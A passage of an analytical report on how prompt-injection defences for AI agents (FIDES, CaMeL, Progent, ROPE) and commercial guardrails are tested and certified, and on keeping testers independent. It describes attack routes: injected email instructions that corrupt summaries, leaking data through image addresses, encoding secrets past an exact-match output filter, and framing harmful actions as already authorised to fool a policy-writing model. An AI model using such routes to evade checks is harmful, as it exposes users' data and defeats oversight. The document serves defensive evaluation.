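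FIDES, CaMeL and the defence by Shi and colleagues do not prevent corrupted answers. In FIDES, an instruction in an email can make the second model return an empty summary, which the agent will deliver without breaking a rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text from their defence's scope, and CaMeL's developers call defending against them a non-goal.

The rules and labels can also be wrong. FIDES's developers report that, with its policy checks on, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. But they had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company installing FIDES has no list of the fields attackers will use, and attackers will look for one that is wrongly labelled as trusted.

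Users can approve a bad request. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the burden on users is light. But the attacker can choose the wording of the email that prompts the request, and a user who has already approved many sensible changes will probably approve a bad one.

### Why a fixed rule gives a different kind of evidence

When every attack on a filter fails, the tester can only put an upper bound on those attackers' success rate. A rule can support a stronger claim. Suppose Postroom's builder adds a rule that allows outgoing mail only to addresses the user has typed. A reviewer can read the rule, and a solver can show that it excludes every other recipient, including those no attacker has tried.

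The proof covers only the rule as written and the calls that reach it. FIDES's proof also assumes that the label on a tool's output accounts for everything the tool read. If a developer forgets that a search tool also returns comments from outsiders, the product is unsafe even though the proof is correct.

Reading a rule can also reveal a fault that thousands of attacks would miss. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They hid three secrets, including an authentication token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker, posing as an ordinary user, sent ten messages a round and revised them based on the replies. Five of the defences leaked secrets within 300 rounds. Checks on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, and security rules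 at both ends of the prompt lasted 277.

The output filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations that included it, although they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. But their scoring program searched replies for the same kind of exact match as the filter. A reply that spelled out the token letter by letter, or encoded it, would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and anyone who read both programs would find it quickly.

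The result is still useful evidence that an attacker's prompts can't change what fixed code does, but it concerns a narrower problem than agent hijacking. The filter looked for a short list of secrets, whereas Postroom's user has thousands of sensitive files and sometimes wants to send one. An agent can also do damage without revealing any secret, for instance by paying the wrong person. Deep and most of his colleagues work for Swept AI, which sells testing of AI systems, and their paper recommends the company's product.

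### How an assessor should proceed

The assessor should first compare the policy with the forbidden outcomes in the scope statement, looking for small errors. For example, a rule that looks for "company.com" anywhere in an address also accepts "company.com.example.net", which could belong to anybody. Definitions also need checking. The overview in *Progent* describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of permitted calls, which leaves it unclear how to treat swapping one permission for another. The formal definition requires approval for a swap, so the assessor should confirm that the code does too.

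Testers must not use the defence's own policy to decide what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, and Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting the runs. One of their general reasons for removing successes was that the policy had allowed the action. That is fair for testing whether FIDES enforces its rules, but a customer also needs to know whether the rules are good enough.

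Next, the assessor should find every route the agent can use to affect the outside world and confirm that each one passes through the check. Costa and colleagues normally check tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. But Postroom's display loads outside images, so a reply can send data to an attacker through an image address, as in EchoLeak. Even a perfect check on the mail tool would miss this. The builder would also have to check replies or stop the display from loading outside images.

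The assessor should then check whether untrusted data can change a label or the policy. If Postroom trusts mail from colleagues, an outsider's email becomes trusted when a colleague forwards it. The assessor should also find out what happens when data has no label, because Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a model writes the policy, the assessor needs to know what the model reads before writing it and who approves changes to it.

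Testers run adaptive attacks last and use the results of the earlier steps to choose targets. They can concentrate on permitted actions, doubtful labels and requests for approval rather than on calls that the rules certainly block.

### The June 2026 test of Progent

Few researchers have tested these defences with adaptive attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues criticised developers for validating them on static benchmarks, which had earlier made filters look strong. Their abstract applies this criticism to every such defence, but in the body of the paper they acknowledge that Progent's developers attacked their own policy-writing model, with success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. They were still right that no independent team had applied the same adaptive tests to all these defences.

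The protocol assumes an attacker who knows the policy. The attacker should optimise text to get past the check, disguise where data came from, deceive the person who approves requests and look for indirect leaks. The tester records successful attacks, completed tasks, requests for approval and added computation.

The team then tested Progent on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both to run the agent and to write policies. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to get the policy-writing model to permit it. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs.

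| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the adaptive result is weak evidence of its strength. In banking, the percentages correspond to 4 successes with the standard attack and 8 with the adaptive one, out of 216 attempts each. In messaging, they correspond to 13 and 5 out of 120. Narisetty and colleagues describe the rise in banking as within one standard deviation, but it was 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3). They suggest that the polite wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, in which case the adaptive attack was worse at hijacking the agent.

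The run also covered little of the team's protocol. They tried one handwritten template, with no automated optimisation and no attack designed to use only permitted tools. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the team's company, LaunchSafe, is building security products on the same principle. The team says the result doesn't establish that such defences resist adaptive attackers.

Ma and colleagues have since run a broader test, in which an automated attacker succeeded in at most 7.7% of AgentDojo cases against Progent and 1.8% against CaMeL, across five models. But the attacker had a small budget, and it developed its attacks on Progent with a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real product might do better.

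### Should certifiers start with permissions?

One view is that certifiers should assess an agent's permissions, and the worst it could do with them, before counting successful injections. An agent that can't send anything outside the company can't leak files by email, however vulnerable it is to prompt injection. Checking permissions also takes little work, and the result doesn't go out of date with each new attack.

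One objection to tight rules is that they stop agents from acting on what they read, which is what people buy them to do. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read something before it knows what to do. This was true of 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 44% of banking and 43% of messaging tasks. With its rules on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent. The rules were meant to block many of the tasks that failed, because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file.

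Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence on this trade-off. The figures below are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. ROPE is a defence that blocks a sensitive action if a key detail came from untrusted content instead of the user.

| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 66.7% | 52.4% |
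| AgentDojo, Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| AgentDyn, none | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| AgentDyn, ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% |

CaMeL got a perfect score, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for each application. They cite another team's test of it on AgentDyn, in which no attack succeeded but the agent completed no tasks.

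Progent's results on AgentDyn are worse for the permissions-first view, because its restrictions stopped the agent from doing most of its useful work without stopping the attacks. In the everyday-assistant tasks, the agent completed 5% of its work and attackers still succeeded in 28.5% of cases. ROPE did much better on both measures, so the trade-off between usefulness and security may depend more on which actions a rule blocks than on how many. But four of the six researchers who ran the test also built ROPE, and nobody should rely on ROPE's figures until an independent team has reproduced them.

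Certifiers should still start with an agent's permissions, because these determine which attacks are worth testing. But they should agree on the list of legitimate tasks beforehand and include some that depend on what an email says. Otherwise a builder could pass by shipping an agent that does almost nothing, and customers would soon loosen the rules. Postroom's builder could instead submit two configurations as separate targets, one that only reads and summarises mail and one that can also send it. A customer who needs only summaries could then buy the safer one.

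## Who tests now: laboratories, auditors, public institutes and developers

Postroom's builder could find several outside testers today, but they would test different parts of the product. Two commercial laboratories have plans that would cover Sieve, the guardrail. Public institutes and competitions would be more likely to attack Heron, the model. One company certifies whole agents and also sells insurance for them. The builder can test everything itself, but it profits from a good result.

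### A laboratory test of guardrails

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, wrote *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing commercial guardrails. The laboratory registered the plan with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, and declares that it follows AMTSO's rules. It considered 18 products for the test, including Google's Model Armor, Check Point's Lakera and Cloudflare's Firewall for AI.

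The laboratory builds an application around a language model and places the guardrail between the two. When a user asks a question, the application sends the question and any documents it has retrieved to the guardrail. If the guardrail finds nothing wrong, it passes the text to the model, then inspects the model's answer on the way back. The laboratory adds invented personal data to the application, along with canary values, which are fake secrets that reveal a leak if they appear in an answer.

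Of the 32 scenarios, 24 test protection and eight test for false positives. Many of the 24 have little to do with instructions from strangers. Some check whether a guardrail catches payment card numbers, floods of requests or invented academic references. Only two have indirect injection in their titles, though a few others are related. One of the two covers instructions in external content, and the other covers instructions hidden in a retrieved document. If all 24 counted equally, a guardrail could fail both completely and still score almost 92%. SecureIQLab intends to weight the results by risk and by relevance to businesses, but the plan doesn't list the weights. For buyers worried about agent hijacking, the results of those two scenarios will therefore be more useful than the overall score.

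The false positive scenarios are the best part of the design. They include a staff training text about prompt injection, a hostile message a user quoted for analysis, a ticket number that looks like a password, and a document so long that it looks like an attempt to overload the system. A guardrail that reacts to suspicious words will do badly on these, much as PIGuard did when it flagged "Password updated."

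SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and discloses any departure from them. Many customers never change the defaults, and the rule stops vendors from tuning their products for the test. But the rule disadvantages products that vendors expect customers to adjust, and the results won't apply to customers who have changed the settings.

The plan is less clear about how hard the attackers will try. It combines automated scripts with attacks by human red-teamers, and some attacks develop over several turns of conversation. But the test cases are largely predefined. The plan sets no attack budget and doesn't require attackers to revise an attack after seeing how a particular guardrail responds.

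In a press release about its testing platform, SecureIQLab (2026) described a more ambitious test than the plan requires, with AI agents that generate and adapt attacks and learn from each engagement. It warned that static scripts would fall behind before anyone published the results. Adaptive agents would make the test stronger, but products tested late might face better attacks than those tested early. The plan includes separate environments for each vendor to prevent "shared learning effects", which may be meant to rule this out. Readers of the final report will need to know which attacks adapted and how many attempts they had.

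### What a score of 92.5% can mean

SecureIQLab gives a guardrail 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, 25% for one it logs but lets through, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. The invented guardrails below show the effect of averaging these scores.

| Guardrail | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Logged only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% | 92.5% |
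| B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 92.5% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A and B have the same score, but A lets one attack in ten through and B stops them all. C also stops every attack but scores 17.5 points lower than A. A company that mainly fears losing its payroll file would be better off with C than with A.

There is good reason to reward logs. SecureIQLab points out in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), its announcement, that security staff can't investigate an attack that a product blocks silently, or connect it with other activity. An attacker who sets off no alerts can also keep trying until something works. But the value of a log depends on what the attacked system can do. A log entry may be enough for someone to correct the problem when a chatbot gives a rude answer, but it arrives too late to stop Postroom from sending out a file. The laboratory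 should publish the share of attacks in each of the four categories, so that buyers can decide how much a log is worth to them.

### Exclusions, withdrawals and marketing rights

The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. One scenario tests whether a guardrail can stop a manipulated model from running an unsafe plugin, but SecureIQLab says it isn't assessing dedicated systems for controlling agents. So a standalone product that enforced rules like Progent's on tool calls would probably be out of scope. Postroom's builder could use the results to choose between Sieve and a rival filter, but not to show that Postroom won't send files to strangers.

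A vendor can ask to withdraw if its product is out of scope or not yet on general sale, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. If the vendor withdraws before the laboratory finishes configuring the products, the report lists it as "Participant, not tested". If it withdraws after testing, the label is "Tested, not published".

The labels are a useful safeguard because a buyer can see that a result exists and ask the vendor for it. However, vendors can still ask to withdraw after seeing their preliminary results, until the dispute period ends. A vendor with a poor score would have a strong incentive to argue that its product was out of scope, and "public interest" is vague enough to cover many arguments. SecureIQLab can also choose how to word the labels.

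According to the plan, the laboratory funds the test independently and no vendor commissioned it, but vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. Those with bad results are unlikely to buy it, so the laboratory probably earns more when products do well. A reputation for leniency would eventually make those rights less valuable, but perhaps not for some years. SecureIQLab's *About Us* also describes the company as an advisory provider that collaborates with security vendors.

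### Missing results and a related test

SecureIQLab planned to publish the results on 20 July 2026, shortly before the Black Hat security conference, but it does not appear to have done so by early October. The register entry, AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), still shows the July date and lists no tested vendors or statement from the laboratory. The entry for a different test, AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026), includes both vendors and a statement. These gaps suggest that the results are unpublished but do not prove it, because SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* explains that the laboratory keeps some reports behind a free membership. The plan also allowed the dates to move if vendors needed time to repair flaws.

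A different test, reported in SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks*, previews what buyers might get. It covered 12 cloud services that protect websites and the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Each faced the same 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. Scores for stopping prompt injection ranged from 35% to 100%, and nine services scored 100%.

A buyer can use this to avoid the weakest service but not to choose among the other nine. Those nine may all be excellent, or the attacks may have been too easy, and finding out would require stronger attackers. The check for false positives was also small. Only 35 of the harmless requests concerned language models, so a service that flagged none of them could still flag up to about 8% of similar requests.

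SecureIQLab's overall ranking could mislead a buyer who reads it quickly. It sorts the services into four tiers, from "Leader" to "Upcomer", by total score, but the totals exclude the language-model results. A service could therefore be a Leader despite a prompt injection score of 35%. Excluding those results is defensible in a test of website protection, as long as nobody uses the tier to sell protection for agents.

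F5, one of the 12 vendors, has a web page advertising a total security score of 97.09% from SecureIQLab for its website protection combined with its AI Guardrails product. F5 also says the guardrail raised protection against AI attacks from 19% to 97% and blocked 95% of prompt injections. The comparison with and without the guardrail is informative, and many vendors don't provide one. But the page gives a false positive figure only for the website firewall, and doesn't mention how many attempts the attackers had or who paid for the evaluation. Readers have to give F5 their contact details to get the full report.

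### NSS Labs and tool calls

NSS Labs, also in Austin, plans to test more of what agents do. In April 2026, it released a methodology for testing "AI Protection Systems", its name for guardrails (NSS Labs, 2026). The methodology's eight dimensions include prompt injection, data theft, performance and the security of agents' tool calls. Keysight Technologies, the programme's lead partner, supports the development and running of the tests. In its summary of version 1.07, NSS Labs treats agents' behaviour as a core area, so the methodology may suit some of the products that SecureIQLab leaves out.

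NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare a product for the test alone. It plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but these could be much less informative than the same number of independent attacks. For example, if a program produced 200,000 variations by rewording 50 tricks, and results for the same trick had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for repeated attempts shows that they would be only as informative as about 167 independent attacks. The laboratory should publish the number of distinct tricks as well as the total number of variations.

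The laboratory doesn't expect any product to do everything, so it tests each one on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This avoids failing a text filter for not controlling tools. But it can also favour vendors that claim less. Suppose one vendor documents only a text filter and passes every test, while another documents the same filter plus control over tool calls and fails a quarter of the tool tests. The first vendor's report looks cleaner, although its product doesn't protect tool calls at all. For a buyer, "not tested" in such a report means that the product hasn't been shown to provide that protection.

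Vendors have also influenced the laboratory's work. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an earlier NSS Labs white paper on how to test guardrails. F5 sells a guardrail that such a test would cover. Vendors know their customers' traffic and can point out unrealistic tests, and Microsoft's representative described the advice as vendor-agnostic. But companies that help define a good test may unintentionally favour attacks that their own products already stop. NSS Labs invited vendors and corporate buyers to comment on the April methodology until 15 May. Publishing those comments would help outsiders judge who had shaped it.

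NSS Labs doesn't appear to have published a later version or any results by early October 2026. For now, buyers can use its methodology as a list of questions for vendors, but not to compare products.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certification has more than 50 controls, or requirements for the agent's vendor. They cover six areas, including security, reliability, and data and privacy. Some address prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents.

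The vendor chooses which agent to submit and picks an AIUC-approved auditor. The auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. If the agent qualifies, AIUC issues the certificate. Audits take place every year and technical retests every quarter. Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC approved.

The quarterly retests are an advantage over a laboratory report that describes a product on one date, because an update can weaken an agent within days. However, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer therefore has to ask the vendor for the latest retest. Zeltser adds that vendors can satisfy some safety and society controls with documents alone, so buyers should also ask what was actually tested.

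Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. Postroom's builder could submit the configuration that only reads mail, then display the certificate beside the one that also sends it. His other concern is that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. He has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits threaten the credibility of SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects its customers' data, and thinks the same could happen to AIUC-1.

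His main criticism is that AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zack Korman, another critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Easier requirements would attract more applicants, an easier test would pass more of them, and each one that passed could become an insurance customer. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies that take payment from the companies they rate.

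AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to keep the test strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The reply has some force, since an ordinary laboratory pays nothing when a product it praised later fails, but how much depends on the sums involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that an easier test would bring AIUC 20 more customers a year, each worth $50,000 in fees and premiums. If the easier test also led to one extra claim of $400,000, AIUC would still come out $600,000 ahead. If the claim were for $3 million, it would lose $2 million. To judge which case is more realistic, an outsider would need to know AIUC's prices, the limits of its cover and how much risk it passes to other insurers.

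Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to worry about losses it doesn't have to pay for. A victim of an attack like EchoLeak might never notice the theft and so never make a claim. AIUC could exclude some kinds of attack from its cover, and a certified vendor might not buy insurance. The founders' argument would be more convincing if AIUC published insurance claims and agents' test results, so that buyers could see whether agents with better results caused fewer losses.

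Older schemes have more independent oversight but don't test for agent hijacking. Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, but the standard doesn't cover what an agent does. SOC 2 is under the authority of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and doesn't cover risks specific to agents. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is guidance and has no direct route to certification. Buyers therefore have to choose between well-supervised certificates about other matters and a relevant certificate that relies on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser advises treating an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, and checking whether the vendor also holds ISO 42001.

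### Public institutes and competitions

CAISI (part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the UK AISI don't sell guardrails or insurance. They have also shown they can write strong attacks, for example in their January 2025 experiment on a Claude model. SecureIQLab, NSS Labs and AIUC have not published comparable evidence of their attackers' skill.

Their tests can help a builder choose a model. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. In some cases, attackers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and handing over users' login details. A government agency has an interest in the result when it compares its country's products with a rival's, so it matters that outsiders can check its methods. The finding is plausible,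 since other tests have also found large differences between models.

Neither institute appears to certify agents or guardrails. CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative could eventually give certifiers common requirements to test against, but someone would still have to do the testing. The institutes choose what they test, and have mostly chosen well-known models, so a small firm such as Postroom's builder can't expect either to examine its product, let alone each new version.

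Gray Swan's competitions attract far more attackers than an institute employs. Different testers can also share the work, as they did in Gray Swan's contest with both institutes. Gray Swan hosted it, several AI developers joined the research, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. CAISI also receives data from the contest, including the participants' attack strategies. It plans to use this data to improve its own measurements and to advise on future contests. A certifier with access to such data could use it to add to its secret set of attacks.

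The main drawback for a buyer is that the contest targeted models without their developers' separate filters. The results would help Postroom's builder choose between Heron and another model, but they wouldn't show whether Sieve stops the attacks that Heron misses. Gray Swan also isn't disinterested, because it runs contests and tests with the developers whose models it attacks. Its published results still include failures by all of those developers' models, which suggests the relationship hasn't stopped it from reporting unfavourable results.

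### Developers and vendors as testers

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can study a model's internal workings, test it before release and switch individual safeguards on and off, as Anthropic did for the Claude Opus 5 system card. Developers can also be frank about weaknesses, as Google DeepMind was about Gemini 4 Argon.

Developers choose their own test scenarios and attackers, and decide which results to publish. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that these choices differ widely. A buyer can't tell whether a missing result means the test went badly or was never run, or whether the developer had trained the model on attacks similar to those in the test.

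Using attacks from an outside group reduces some of these problems. For example, the results for repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 came from attacks by Gray Swan. An outside attacker has less reason than the developer to stop once the score looks good. But the developer may still decide which safeguards are on and whether to release the results. The buyer should check whether the contract required the developer to publish them, which is rarely clear from a system card.

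Some security vendors rate other companies' agents. Adversa AI, which sells security testing and protection for agents, announced a rating of 100 popular agents in *AIRQ* (2026). The rating scores how exposed an agent is to attack, how much damage it could do and what controls it has. It applies the idea of looking at permissions early, and Adversa AI has published the method for others to use. Contributors and reviewers came from several industry and standards organisations.

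Adversa AI reports that 98% of the agents are "critically vulnerable out of the box", meaning that their default settings include the whole "lethal trifecta" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Postroom would be in this group, as would most agents that can answer a stranger's email. A successful injection could do serious damage in such an agent, but the figure does not measure how often injections would succeed. It is also of little help in choosing between agents, because nearly all of them do badly on it. Adversa AI also finds that nobody can independently verify 83% of vendors' security claims. That may well be right, but the company sells testing and so has a commercial interest in the finding.

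### Comparing the testers

Postroom's builder could choose Sieve from a laboratory report, choose Heron using competition results and obtain an AIUC-1 certificate for the whole agent. Even then, buyers might have no public record of how Heron and Sieve performed together, in an agent able to send mail, against skilled attackers with a stated budget. AIUC comes closest to providing this because it tests complete agents, but buyers would have to ask the builder for the details.

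In the table below, "skill" means published evidence that the tester's attackers can beat well-defended targets. The laboratories' attackers may be better than the evidence so far shows.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Coverage of agents | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureIQLab | Funds its own test; sells marketing rights to vendors | Not yet shown for this test | Guardrails with default settings | Slight; excludes standalone agent and MCP firewalls | Detailed plan; results due in July 2026 apparently not out |
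| NSS Labs | Vendors supported its earlier white paper | Not yet shown for this test | Guardrails, tested on their documented features | Includes tool calls | Methodology only, as far as is known |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC writes the rules, tests, certifies and insures | No comparable public evidence | The agent that the vendor submits, plus the auditor's evidence | Whole agents, within a scope the vendor chooses | Buyers should ask the vendor for the audit's scope and the latest retest |
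| CAISI and UK AISI | No product to sell; possible national interests | Strong | Mainly models in simulated workplaces | Agents built for the test, rarely commercial products | Posts and papers on selected models |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Works with the developers it tests | Strong, with hundreds of attackers | Models without separate filters | Several kinds of agent task | Success rates for named models; most attacks withheld |
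| Developers | Test their own products | Often strong | Best of all, including unreleased models | Varies; may include the full product | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Adversa AI | Sells security for agents | Its rating scores exposure and controls, not success rates | 100 popular agents | Broad | Open method and a public report |

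## Keeping the tester independent of those it tests

If a laboratory fails Postroom, the builder may take next year's business to another laboratory. The laboratory can avoid failing it without falsifying anything. It can choose a slightly weaker attack program, stop after 50 attempts or decide that a borderline leak doesn't count, and it could defend each of these choices individually. Vendors can also influence a tester without paying for the test. Some testers sell advice or badges to the companies they test, and some vendors control who may test a product or publish the results. A vendor can also send the laboratory a version that no customer will ever use.

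### When the vendor chooses and pays

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and waste water.

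The audit system already had safeguards that a certification scheme might copy. Audit teams had to renew their licences every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

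All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, assigned each an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

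Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, mostly at the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

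Buyers of certified agents could look for a pattern that appeared in the false reports. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the reported particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. If a certificate allowed attackers to break up to 10% of payroll scenarios, buyers could check whether most certified agents scored 8% or 9%. Such a cluster could be innocent, because builders may stop improving a product once it passes. Duflo and colleagues considered the same explanation for the plants and could rule it out only by using the repeat measurements.

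The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They warn that the system's effect might also weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator found the results convincing enough to require random assignment from 2015.

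### How far the Gujarat results apply to agent testing

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors, but J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to expect similar results from adapted reforms elsewhere. Agent testers also have a motive to please their clients, but some of the remedies would be harder to apply in agent testing.

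Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the law required an audit, but Postroom's builder could abandon its application and try an easier scheme if it were assigned a strict laboratory. Random assignment would deter leniency only if buyers valued this certificate enough for builders to accept the risk of a strict tester. The Gujarat experiment also had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of laboratories can currently attack agents well. Assigning one of three laboratories at random would still prevent the builder from choosing, but each laboratory would expect to test the same builder again soon.

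Repeat measurements are also harder to interpret. In Gujarat, the typical repeat visit took place ten days after the auditor's and used the same standard procedure, so a large gap between the two readings was suspicious. A second laboratory might break more of Postroom's scenarios because its attackers were better or luckier. The certifier could ask it to rerun the first laboratory's recorded attacks and judge a sample of the results again. This would expose false records, but not a half-hearted search for new attacks by the first laboratory.

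To detect that, the certifier could send the laboratory a copy with a planted weakness, the same check that a laboratory can run on its own attackers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman for much the same idea, in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to change anything because pollution varies by itself. A laboratory that misses one planted weakness may only have been unlucky, but one that misses four out of five needs better attackers or should stop testing.

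Rechecks need to go with central payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an easy pass wins a laboratory $50,000 of future business, the certifier rechecks a fifth of all tests, and a recheck exposes leniency half the time. The laboratory would have a one in ten chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the gain. If the builder can't choose the laboratory, it can't offer that future business, and a much smaller penalty would be enough. But without rechecks, a centrally paid laboratory would still be free to take a bribe. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about higher fees for auditors.

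### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. In an earlier draft of the Gujarat paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) cite International Monetary Fund figures on collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. By mid-2009, 80% of those that Standard & Poor's rated AAA, its top grade, between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade.

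These downgrades don't prove that payment biased the ratings, because an agency could have honestly misjudged the housing market. Two studies address bias more directly. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

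Neither study was an experiment, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But it comes from a market of large firms with valuable reputations, so it casts doubt on the argument that laboratories will stay honest simply to protect their own.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, a reform that testing laboratories could easily copy. In theoretical work, Bolton and colleagues found that ratings are especially likely to be inflated when part of the payment comes after the rating is complete. A laboratory testing Postroom should therefore collect its whole fee before it runs the first attack.

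### Advice and badges

A laboratory can test a product for free and still depend on the product's vendor for income. SecureIQLab, for example, may depend on vendors buying marketing rights. A laboratory could charge a single fee, fixed in advance, for the right to quote the complete result, good or bad, instead of selling a badge once the results are known.

Selling advice creates a different problem, because a laboratory that has helped to configure Sieve would be testing its own work. Advice can also be more profitable than testing. Duflo and colleagues report in a draft that many of Gujarat's best-reputed auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting. If the fee doesn't cover a serious test, the best attackers may also leave testing for consulting.

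Buyers should be suspicious if a laboratory's consulting clients regularly do better than other vendors, or if almost every vendor reaches the top tier. A certifier can require the laboratory to publish a list of its clients and the share of its income that comes from vendors. It can also bar the laboratory from testing anyone it has advised in the past two years, though the length is a matter of judgement. After earlier scandals, US law restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues object that such reforms left the main problem in place, since companies still hired their own auditors. AIUC-1 would need more than limits on consulting, because one company writes the rules, runs the tests and sells the insurance.

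### NSS Labs, CrowdStrike and the right to publish

A vendor that can't influence the test may still try to stop people from reading the results. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results. Network Associates, which then owned McAfee's antivirus software, barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent, until a New York court stopped the practice in 2003.

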